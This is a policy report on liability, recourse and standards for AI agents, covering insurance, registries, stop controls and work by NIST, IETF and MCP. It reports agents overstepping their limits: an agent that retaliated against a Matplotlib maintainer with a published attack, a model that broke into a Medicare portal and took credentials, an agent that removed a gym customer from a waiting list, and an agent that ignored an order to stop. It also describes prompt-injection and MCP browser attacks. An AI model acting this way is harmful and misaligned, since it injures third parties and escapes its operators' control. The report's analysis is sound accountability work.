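The main objection is that the deployer may have little control over the model. A small travel company that rents access to a model can't examine its training or correct a tendency to follow planted instructions. The proposal also doesn't protect people who run personal agents. A traveller who runs one is the deployer, and so would be liable for their own loss and for any harm to strangers.

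### Making the developer pay

A developer can fix a flaw once for all its users. Suppose a flaw costs each of a million people $5. None of them will sue over that amount, and individual deployers may not notice a pattern. But a developer liable for the full $5 million would have good reason to look for the cause. Developers also have the test results and technical staff to find it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, contains a version of this idea. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). As described, it would help the gym customer more clearly than the traveller, who is a user of the agent and may not count as a third party.

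But a developer often can't see how others use its model. It didn't choose the $800 credential, and if no one can fully prevent prompt injection, it can't promise that the model will always ignore planted text. Strict liability might make it refuse useful but risky customers, or stop publishing models that people can download and modify. Courts could reduce this problem by dividing the loss according to how much each company contributed to it. That would leave the traveller waiting while the companies argued over their shares, unless the law required one of them to pay in full first and recover the other's share later.

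### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to have insurance so that an injured pedestrian gets paid even if the driver can't pay. Deployers of agents could face the same requirement. Insurers would charge careful companies less, which could spread good practices faster than lawsuits do. For example, an insurer might offer a discount for credentials that expire quickly or for limits enforced outside the model.

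Insurance works best when losses are independent, and agents that share a model may all fail together. Suppose 100,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1,000 loss. The expected total is $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $31,000, so the insurer can predict its costs well. If all the agents share one flaw that attackers exploit once in a hundred years, the expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $100 million in the year of the attack.

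| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $1 million | $0 |
| Loss in the worst case considered | Slightly above $1 million | $100 million |

Insurers also have few years of claims to estimate these probabilities from. Some would rather avoid the risk, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A legal requirement to buy insurance would achieve little if nobody sold it at a tolerable price, so a government might have to cover the most extreme losses. Lawmakers would still have to decide what triggers a payment, because ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable.

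### Legal personhood for agents

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The best argument for this status comes from company law. A company has no mind, but it can own property, make contracts and pay damages, so an injured person doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. Similarly, an agent with its own money could compensate people when the chain of developers, deployers and sub-agents is too complicated to trace.

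The objection to legal personhood is that an agent could be sued but might have no money to pay damages. A company could give each agent $100, let it take large risks, keep the profits, and leave injured people with no one to sue but the agent. Requiring each agent to hold adequate funds would prevent this, but personhood would then add little to compulsory insurance. It is also unclear which legal person would owe the debt when one agent can run as a thousand copies. In 2018, over 150 experts in AI, law and related fields signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea, which the Commission didn't adopt. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

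### Blaming the nearest human

Any of these rules could go wrong if courts assume that an operator who was present was also in control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a failure despite having little real control. The operator can protect the company that designed the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

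In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety practices and found that the company had done too little to counter the tendency of people supervising automated systems to stop paying attention.

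Approval requests could put users of AI agents in a similar position, because people can easily approve a dangerous request among many ordinary ones, as most of Anthropic's testers did. If clicking "allow" made the user bear the loss, a company could reduce its liability by asking more often. A fairer test would consider what the screen showed, how many requests the person had already answered that day, and whether they could realistically have stopped the action. A traveller who agreed to "Book non-refundable room for $700?" has a much weaker complaint than one who agreed to "Continue with booking?" as the sixtieth request of the afternoon, although the log might record both as approved.

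## How people can stop, reverse or contest an agent's actions

The traveller with the $700 room pays first under nearly every legal rule, so their rights are worth little without a practical way to use them. Recourse is a sequence of steps, and most depend on something a designer had to build before the agent acted.

| Step | What has to exist beforehand | How it commonly fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
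| Learn that an agent acted | A notice to everyone the action affects | The notice reaches only the agent's user, or an inbox that nobody watches |
| Find the responsible party | A link from the agent to a person or company, and a way to contact them | The agent uses an anonymous account |
| Stop further action | A control outside the model that reaches sub-agents and scheduled tasks | The main agent stops and the rest carry on |
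| Reverse what can be reversed | A saved copy, or a period in which the other side will cancel | The action is final immediately |
| Contest the rest | A reviewer who has the records and can change the outcome | The reviewer repeats the first answer |
| Obtain compensation | Evidence, and someone able to pay | The claim costs more than the loss |

An agent's user can usually draw on an account, a contract, a card and a history of the conversation. A stranger harmed by the agent may have none of these. In the Australian gym case, *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the user had asked OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, to book a morning class. The agent removed a customer from the waiting list. That customer had no relationship with the user or with any company behind the agent, and might have mistaken the removal for an ordinary fault in the gym's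 software.

### An agent's attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to offer a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, closed the submission. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the incident that week.

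In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh describes how he tried to respond to the attack. He learned of it quickly because the agent had linked to it in the discussion of its code, but he couldn't find out whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, which people can install on their own computers. He publicly asked the owner to come forward, and asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by posting a secret code from one of its accounts.

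The operator contacted him about six days after the attack, but stayed anonymous. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine, which protected their personal data. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

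Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that an operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote it. The Shamblog supports the first explanation with GitHub records showing that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack in the eighth hour. But the operator's account cannot be verified, and Shambaugh's options were much the same whichever explanation was true.

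Shambaugh could not find the responsible party, and this delayed the later steps. The agent ran for six more days. It published an apology, but the attack stayed online, and about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. He could ask the operator to shut the agent down only after the operator chose to contact him, and he had no named person to sue.

Shambaugh had more success with Ars Technica, a technology news site that ran an article about the incident with quotations an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Within days of his public complaint, the site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh knew whom to complain to, and both the site and the reporter had reputations to protect.

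Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because deletion would have destroyed the public record. Hosting sites therefore need an option between leaving an account alone and erasing it, such as freezing the account and hiding the disputed post while keeping the evidence.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a registry that would link each agent to a responsible person or company. A neutral party could hold the owner's identity and disclose it through a legal process if the agent caused harm. The registry would have given Shambaugh somewhere to send a claim, but only if the operator had registered. Someone who wants to stay hidden has little reason to register voluntarily, so sites such as GitHub would probably have to require registration for agents that publish or contribute code.

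### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the Australian government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. According to the company's account, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure, then discovered a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and source code as it continued to search.

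Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
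| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have all heard | 92 |

The first step failed in this case. OpenAI identified itself, so Services Australia never had to trace the agent, but its staff began investigating only on day 84. OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public, which was checked once a day, and the warning went unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

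The warning also contained an error. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This matters because an agency that knows its passwords or keys were taken can replace them. An early report is still better than a complete one that arrives months later, provided the company has to correct it as it learns more.

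### Incident reports and contact points

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. EU law generally gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. If a similar deadline had started on 12 August, the report would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than OpenAI's email but still 57 days after the breach. Such a deadline starts only when the company notices the problem. To notice the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they ran. A rule limited to personal data might not have applied, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

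In November 2026, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstated this by presenting mandatory reporting as settled.

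Deadlines also need enforcement, including against governments. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia had been slow to report data breaches to the privacy regulator. It reported 165 breaches over seven years, and had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them.

Developers can't report harm that they don't observe. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes infectious text to a second agent. The first agent's deployer would not see the damage to the second. They therefore want affected people and agents to be able to file reports. These reports would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, because no company monitors those agents.

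Such a system also needs a way to filter out false reports, which agents could produce in large numbers, and staff to act on the genuine ones. When Chan and colleagues wrote, several civil society groups were collecting reports of AI incidents, but no government or company was committed to responding. They suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to encourage companies to share mistakes. That would help engineers prevent further incidents, but people who had been harmed might not get the facts they need to make a claim.

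A stranger therefore also needs a direct way to contact the operator. Since 2022, an internet standard called security.txt has given websites a fixed place to publish a contact for security problems. Operators could publish a similar contact alongside the keys their agents use to sign requests. But Services Australia had a public address too, and the message still waited there. Reports of an active break-in should alert someone on duty, and the sender should get a reference number and a date to expect an answer by.

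The service where an agent acted can help even when the agent's operator can't be found. For example, a gym could message customers whenever they leave a waiting list and include a button to rejoin at the same place. This would work whether the cause was an agent, a hacker or the customer's own mistake, and the customer wouldn't have to prove which.

### Stopping an agent and its sub-agents

A stop control has to work outside the model, because an agent may carry on after its user tells it to stop, as the agent that deleted a researcher's emails did. Closing the main agent may not be enough either, because its sub-agents may still be running and it may have scheduled tasks for later. Rathbun's operator, quoted in The Shamblog, said they had told the agent to set scheduled reminders for "almost everything", so closing one session would probably not have stopped it for long.

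One solution is to give the whole job a single number and require every sub-agent and scheduled task to register under it. When the traveller presses stop, the system cancels everything with that number and shows which parts have confirmed they stopped. If a part doesn't confirm, the system can withdraw that part's tokens, within the time limits described earlier.

Sub-agents at other companies may miss the message to stop. Engineers can handle this with a *lease*, a permission to run that expires unless the agent renews it. Suppose each agent renews its lease every five minutes with the agent directly above it. A sub-agent three steps below the main agent could then run for almost 15 minutes after the traveller stops the main agent, because each level may have renewed just before the level above it stopped. If every agent instead renews with one central service, the longest delay is five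 minutes, but a fault in that service would stop every agent that depends on it.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish. It might have cancelled a traveller's old flight but not yet booked the new one. Since the 1980s, database engineers have handled a similar problem with *sagas*, in which every step has a matching step that compensates for it, such as "book hotel" and "cancel hotel". If the job stops early, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. A step that has no good compensation should come as late as possible, so the agent should cancel the old flight only after the airline has confirmed the new one.

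Deciding how much control to give strangers is harder. If anybody could stop any agent, a company could shut down its competitors' agents with false complaints. It would be safer for the operator to pause only the agent's posts about one person, or its contact with them, while somebody checks the complaint. This would have suited Shambaugh, who mainly needed the agent to stop writing about him.

### Reversible and provisional actions

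If the user controls the environment, software can save a copy of it before the agent starts and restore it afterwards. Chan and colleagues cite a system that does this for actions by language models. Outside that environment, the user generally needs someone else's cooperation to reverse an action. For example, a hotel has to agree to cancel a booking. Some actions can't be fully undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

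Sellers often have good reason to resist reversals. A hotel, for example, can't plan how many rooms to sell if it can't predict cancellations. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might intervene where the benefits of reversal outweigh this harm. There are precedents in travel. American rules require airlines to let customers either cancel a booking without penalty or hold it at the quoted price for 24 hours, if they book at least seven days before departure. California has required a similar 24-hour cancellation period for hotel rooms since July 2024, for bookings made at least 72 hours before check-in. These advance-booking conditions give sellers time to find another customer. The EU's general 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase, however, excludes accommodation for specific dates.

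A provisional period can also delay a purchase the user wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent booking in 10,000 goes badly wrong and costs the user $400, and that users notice 75% of these errors within the period. Making all 10,000 bookings provisional saves $300 on average, or three cents per booking, which is hardly worth any inconvenience. If the system delays only the 200 most unusual bookings, and these include the bad one 80% of the time, it saves $240 on average, or $1.20 per delayed booking. The $700 room would be an obvious candidate for delay, while a $290 room at a familiar hotel could go through immediately.

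Easy reversals may also make people careless. Chan and colleagues warn that if someone else paid for an agent's mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users would have less reason to watch their agents. They suggest countering this with insurance terms such as deductibles. British rules on bank-transfer fraud already work somewhat like this. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, but can usually deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for fraud.

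### Card disputes and signed receipts

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment through the banks, so the cardholder doesn't need the seller's consent. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, that bank takes the money back through the card network, and the seller can respond with evidence. In the United States, the legal right to dispute a credit-card charge lasts 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, and the bank must finish within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter.

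A chargeback works well if the hotel charged $700 for a $300 room or never provided one. It works poorly when an agent makes a bad decision, because the hotel charged the agreed price for a real room. The traveller would have to dispute the agent's authority, which is difficult after they have given the agent their card, as the previous section explained.

The dispute can be even harder if the agent used the traveller's login. Since April 2023, Visa's rules have let a seller answer some fraud claims by citing two earlier purchases that the cardholder didn't dispute, if details such as the device or internet address match. An agent working in the traveller's own browser uses the traveller's device and address, so the hotel's evidence could look strong even if planted text had caused the booking.

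Signed receipts would give the bank better evidence. A useful receipt would record the exact terms, the agent that accepted them, the spending limit it presented, and the deadline for cancelling. The traveller should have a copy that the travel company can't alter, since the dispute may be with that company. Receipts would also protect sellers from false claims. A traveller who regretted authorising $700 would have trouble blaming the agent if the signed limit was $700.

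Chargebacks don't help third parties who have no transaction to dispute, such as Shambaugh and the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

### The right to a human reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, using their personal data, if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An example is the automatic refusal of an online loan. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human involvement, give their side and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

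This right covers much less than people might expect from agents:

- An unwanted hotel booking is unlikely to have a significant enough effect, and so is a lost place in a gym class.
- The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal purposes, which may exclude someone who runs a personal agent to manage their own bookings. Publishing an attack on the open web would be harder to describe as purely personal.
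- A company avoids this particular rule if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if that person decides badly.
- Companies normally have a month to answer a request, which is too slow for a traveller who needs the money back before the trip.

The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but the explanation doesn't reverse the decision. For harmful posts, the Digital Services Act may be more useful, because it requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content and larger online platforms to offer an appeal that software can't decide alone. A European in Shambaugh's position could use it against a platform without knowing who ran the agent.

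Human review can easily become a formality, and the approval experiments described earlier give some reason to expect this. Reviewers may have only seconds per case, see only the software's own summary, or lack permission to change the result. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic.

Reviewers can change a large share of the decisions that people contest. The health research organisation KFF found that private insurers running health plans for older Americans fully or partly reversed about 82% of the treatment refusals that people appealed in 2023. People appealed only about 12% of refusals, and probably chose stronger cases, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The low appeal rate does suggest that a right to review helps few people if they have to discover it and pursue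 it themselves.

A company could test its reviewers by including cases with known errors in their work and publishing the share they correct. Reviewers would also need the original instructions, the receipt and the power to issue a refund. To limit costs, software could grant refunds automatically in clear cases and pass refusals and disputed facts to a person.

### The $700 room, with and without recourse

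Suppose the sub-agent has already booked the non-refundable room because nobody enforced the $300 limit. The trip is three weeks away. In the second column, the travel company and the hotel have adopted the designs above.

| Step | Without these features | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn | The traveller notices the charge on a card statement two weeks later | The traveller gets an alert within a minute, because the price is unusual |
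| Find | The hotel's records show only the traveller's name | The receipt names the sub-agent and the travel company, with a contact for each |
| Stop | The traveller closes the main agent, but the sub-agent goes on to book airport transfers | One control stops both agents and cancels their scheduled tasks |
| Reverse | The hotel refuses, because the rate was non-refundable | The booking is provisional for 24 hours, so the traveller cancels it |
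| Contest | A chatbot repeats the terms of service | Nothing is left to contest |
| Obtain compensation | The traveller loses $400 by using the room, or $700 otherwise | The traveller has lost nothing |

If the traveller is asleep or on a flight for the whole 24 hours, the booking becomes final and the last two steps are needed. A reviewer at the travel company can see the $300 instruction, the $800 credential and the $700 receipt together. If the traveller keeps the room, the company might refund the extra $400 less a $50 deductible, so it would pay $350. The hotel keeps its $700, which is fair if it never saw the $300 limit.

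## Who sets the defaults and how they can be kept open to change

The travel company could build an alert and a stop control by itself. A signed receipt is harder because the hotel must issue it and the traveller's bank must be able to read it. Nobody can order all three businesses to use the same format, but several kinds of organisation can make one format much easier to use than the others.

### Who decides, and by what power

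AI companies can act fastest because they set their products' defaults. Anthropic moved many Claude Code users from manual approval to automated review this way. Companies that supply the underlying technology can have a similar influence. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional monitoring in hardware. A company that builds its agents on this platform will probably start with Nvidia's way of representing permissions, whatever a standards body later recommends.

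Large websites set defaults by refusing or restricting access for agents. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, finds that eBay bans "buy-for-me agents" in its user agreement, while Shopify requires a human review step and steers developers towards its own checkout. Amazon has repeatedly changed its robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors a site doesn't want, to keep AI agents out. Agents can ignore that file, so Amazon also needs technical blocks or legal claims, and the Ninth Circuit weakened one such claim in the Perplexity case. Smaller sites have less power to refuse, because a small hotel that blocks agents may lose bookings to one that allows them.

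Payment networks can attach financial consequences to a rule, as the American card networks did in 2015 to speed up the move to chip cards. Mastercard and Visa now have their own frameworks for purchases by agents. The networks have no influence where no card is involved, so they could not help the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list.

Standards bodies usually can't force anyone to follow their protocols, the shared rules by which programs communicate. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* argues that these protocols still matter a great deal for agents. Anyone can build an agent from a model, a simple loop and some tools, so no company or government controls who builds one. But a protocol makes some agents easier to build than others, and most developers will build the easier ones.

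Governments can pass laws, as Congress did for signed phone calls, and they are also large customers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) covers recommendations to US agencies and their cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. A provider that changes its product for federal agencies may sell the same product to everyone else. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that institutions that engage early may help shape agent standards before those standards affect government purchasing and supervision. This advice is sensible, but institutions that can pay a law firm to track consultations are best able to follow it.

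### The standards bodies in December 2026

NIST has so far settled few of the many questions it has asked about agent identity. In February 2026 it launched a programme to advance industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST took comments on its concept paper on agent identity until 2 April and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk outline by the head of NIST's digital identity programme.

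That outline, for a talk on 10 November, refers to a "planned" project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and receive authority. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it "potential" and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces the concept paper's "AI".) NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has yet to publish a draft project description. Booth and three colleagues published their design tenets in October as a blog post, which has less formal standing than the token guidelines NIST finished in September.

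Two IETF working groups handle most of the relevant material. One maintains OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, works on how programs in different systems identify themselves to each other. Flanagan recounts that participants at the groups' joint session in San Francisco in November discussed an old ambiguity in OAuth. A client identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, and people haven't always been precise about which they mean.

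The same meeting included a session on a proposal called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) argues that when agents act across several services, it is hard to audit what happened and hold anyone accountable. The technical draft behind the proposal, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes records from which an investigator could reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intent to the final action, even if the delegation changed along the way. The IETF declined an earlier request for a session in July. The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore whether a subject deserves a working group, so the proposal is still several steps from being a standard. The organisers told the OAuth group, in a message signed Mirja and Henk, that they expected their work to depend on that group's work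 on authorisation and delegation. Most proposals for recording chains of agents are also still drafts.

The OpenID Foundation's contribution is mainly general-purpose. NIST highlights the foundation's Authorization API, which gives programs a standard way to check with a separate policy service whether an action is allowed. A hotel's booking system could use it to check whether a particular agent may spend $700. The FIDO Alliance is still at an early stage in its work on credentials that tie an agent to its user. Its chief executive wrote for the World Economic Forum in September that every agent needs a verifiable identity, limits set by its user, and authority that the user can withdraw at any time. He presented most of this as work still to do.

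| Body | Finished | In progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Guidelines on protecting tokens | Agent identity project, still gathering comments |
| IETF | OAuth token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests | Transaction tokens, WIMSE, chains of agents, the AUDIT proposal |
| OpenID Foundation | Authorization API, Shared Signals Framework | Applying these to chains of agents |
| FIDO Alliance | Passkeys | Agent credentials tied to users, payment mandates based on AP2 |

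The finished items all suit people or ordinary software, though companies can adapt them for agents. Almost all the work specific to agents is in the right-hand column, and until it is finished, companies choose their own defaults.

### The Model Context Protocol, from one company to many

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how quickly such a choice can spread. Anthropic released it in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Linking ten AI products to 50 services could require up to 500 separate connections, one for each pair, but a shared protocol reduces this to 60 connectors, one for each product and service. At a conference in April, MCP co-creator David Soria Parra said developers adopted it for this reason and not because it was exceptional, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026).

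Its supporters publish several measures of adoption. The figures below come from Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the April conference report, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code that programmers include in their own products.

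| Date | Reported adoption |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Over 97 million SDK downloads a month, 10,000 active servers |
| April 2026 | Over 110 million SDK downloads a month |
| July 2026 | Over 400 million SDK downloads a month, over 950 servers in Claude's directory |
| August 2026 | Tool calls from ChatGPT users at 98 times their January level |

Downloads overstate the number of people who chose MCP. Automated systems often download the same code each time they build a program, and OpenAI's agent SDK and the popular toolkit LangChain both install MCP automatically. The ChatGPT figure measures actual use, but it is a ratio with no published baseline. Together, the figures leave little doubt that MCP is widely used, including in products that compete with Anthropic's.

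Ownership of MCP has spread more widely than control over its technical decisions. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects. By April the Agentic AI Foundation had 170 member organisations and a board chair from Amazon's cloud business. Anyone can propose a technical change, but a maintainer must sponsor it, the core maintainers decide whether to accept it, and the lead maintainers can veto that decision. Soria Parra and Delimarsky sign *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) as lead maintainers, and Soria Parra works at Anthropic.

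The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Model Context Protocol*, lists 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organisations. It also dates the first contribution to July 2019, more than five years before MCP's release, so the totals probably include people who worked on older code. Boysel (2026), in *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, tracked 116 open-source agent projects and found that some kinds of project depend heavily on a few contributors, and that the number of known security flaws without a fix had grown about 2.6 times in six months.

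MCP's maintainers have made large changes despite its wide adoption. The July 2026 version brings MCP's login rules into line with how companies use OAuth. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that it also makes agents check which authorization server has answered them, which blocks attempts by one server to pose as another. The same version removed the long-lived sessions MCP had relied on, so any available server can now handle any request. GitHub (2026) told developers that all the leading SDKs still supported older versions. Because so many developers use the same few SDKs, their maintainers can do much of the conversion for everyone.

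For the same reason, an unsafe default in an SDK can reach a great many products. At the April conference, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed how a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to operate MCP tools on the visitor's own computer. The attack took about three seconds in Chrome. The MCP specification already contained a warning about it, but many SDKs did not protect against it by default.

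### Registries and approved agents

A hotel that receives requests from thousands of unfamiliar agents would like someone else to check the agents. One option is a central registry, which could record who is responsible for each agent, or go further and list only approved ones.

Large companies already use registries internally. Amazon's central registry helps employees find agent tools and scans for agents whose combined tools let them read private data, encounter untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Text planted in that content could make such an agent send the data to an attacker. A reviewer who sees only one of the tools could miss the danger, because each might look harmless by itself. Uber also routes its agents' tools through a registry, and examines outside tools much more strictly than its own. It runs over 60,000 agent tasks a week, far too many for each team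 to investigate every tool itself.

A public registry could offer similar benefits, for instance by withdrawing a faulty agent's listing everywhere at once. But it would make rules for strangers and competitors, whereas Amazon and Uber make rules for their own employees, who can complain to a manager.

In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer fears that agents could come to depend on a handful of gatekeepers. Even an agent with a valid identity and its user's permission could be useless if the companies that control access to websites and data refuse to deal with it. He accepts that agents must identify themselves, and wants their credentials to work across platforms.

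Cost can exclude people even when nobody intends it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which comments on NIST's consultation, argues that compliance costs in general fall harder on smaller firms. If approval cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year, a company with a million users would pay five cents per user, a developer with 500 users would pay $100 per user, and someone who wrote an agent for their own use would pay the full $50,000.

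Registries are easier to defend if they keep registration separate from approval. Internet domain names work roughly this way. Almost anyone can register one cheaply through any of many companies, and having one is no evidence of good character. An agent registry could hold each owner's identity in confidence, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, and leave each website to decide which agents to admit. This would preserve most of the benefit for people like Scott Shambaugh, who needed to find an agent's operator. It would help the hotel less, because the hotel would still have to decide whether to trust a registered agent it didn't know. The hotel could reasonably ask for an outside security check for a large payment, but it has little reason to require one from an agent that is only reading room prices.

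Websites might still turn registration into approval by admitting only agents from a few well-known developers. Competition law offers one check on this. Rinehart notes that the European Commission has opened an investigation into Meta over WhatsApp rules that restrict other companies' AI chatbots. Such investigations often take years, and a small developer may close before one ends.

### Acting early or waiting

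In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology that is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, compared eight agent protocols and frameworks and found them incompatible with one another. Translating between every pair would take 28 translators, and each could break or open a security hole when either of its systems changed. They propose agreeing now on a few basic elements, built from existing web technology, for how agents exchange messages, describe their interactions, keep track of a task and find each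 other. The economist John Horton, whom Rinehart quotes, wants policymakers to write pro-competitive rules for shopping agents before practices settle.

Rinehart is wary of early mandates. He discusses a proposal by Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas to give users a right to send agents to websites, provided that each agent identifies itself, acts only at its user's direction and takes no more data than it needs. He objects that websites would have to rebuild their systems before settled standards exist, and that an agent can make far more requests than a human shopper. He also opposes choosing one protocol now, because nobody knows which will prove most robust, and because capable agents may learn to translate between protocols.

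The two positions overlap, since Sharma and colleagues also oppose a single compulsory protocol. They cite the OSI network standards, an elaborate official design that lost to the simpler TCP/IP, the basis of today's internet. Some evidence also suggests that companies will reduce fragmentation themselves. IBM's agent protocol has merged into Google's, and Google designed its shopping protocol to work with MCP.

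They do disagree about translation. An agent may be able to translate a hotel search well enough, and a mistake there does little harm. Translating "at most $300 in total" for a system that supports only "at most $300 per booking" could be expensive, and the translating agent might be the one the limit is supposed to control. That is a good reason to agree early on how to express authority, and to leave search and conversation to competition. None of the four elements Sharma and colleagues propose is a way to express a spending limit.

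The dilemma is also less severe if an early choice is cheap to correct, and Collingridge recommended choosing such options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting a design now costs $1 million, while waiting until the best design is clear costs $6 million in conversion and harm along the way. Replacing a wrong early design costs $10 million if it is hard to revise and $3 million if it is easy.

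| | Adopt now, hard to revise | Adopt now, easy to revise | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost if the early design is right | $1 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Cost if it is wrong | $11 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Average if each is equally likely | $6 million | $2.5 million | $6 million |

In the example, acting early and waiting lead to the same average loss if the design is hard to revise, so people could argue about the timing indefinitely. If the design is easy to revise, acting early leads to a smaller average loss, even if the first attempt is certain to fail. The example leaves out the resources needed to make a design revisable, which can be substantial.

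### Versions and expiry dates

*Version negotiation* lets old and new systems work together. One program lists the protocol versions it supports, and the other chooses the newest version they share. Web encryption has done this since the 1990s, which allowed browsers and websites to upgrade at different times.

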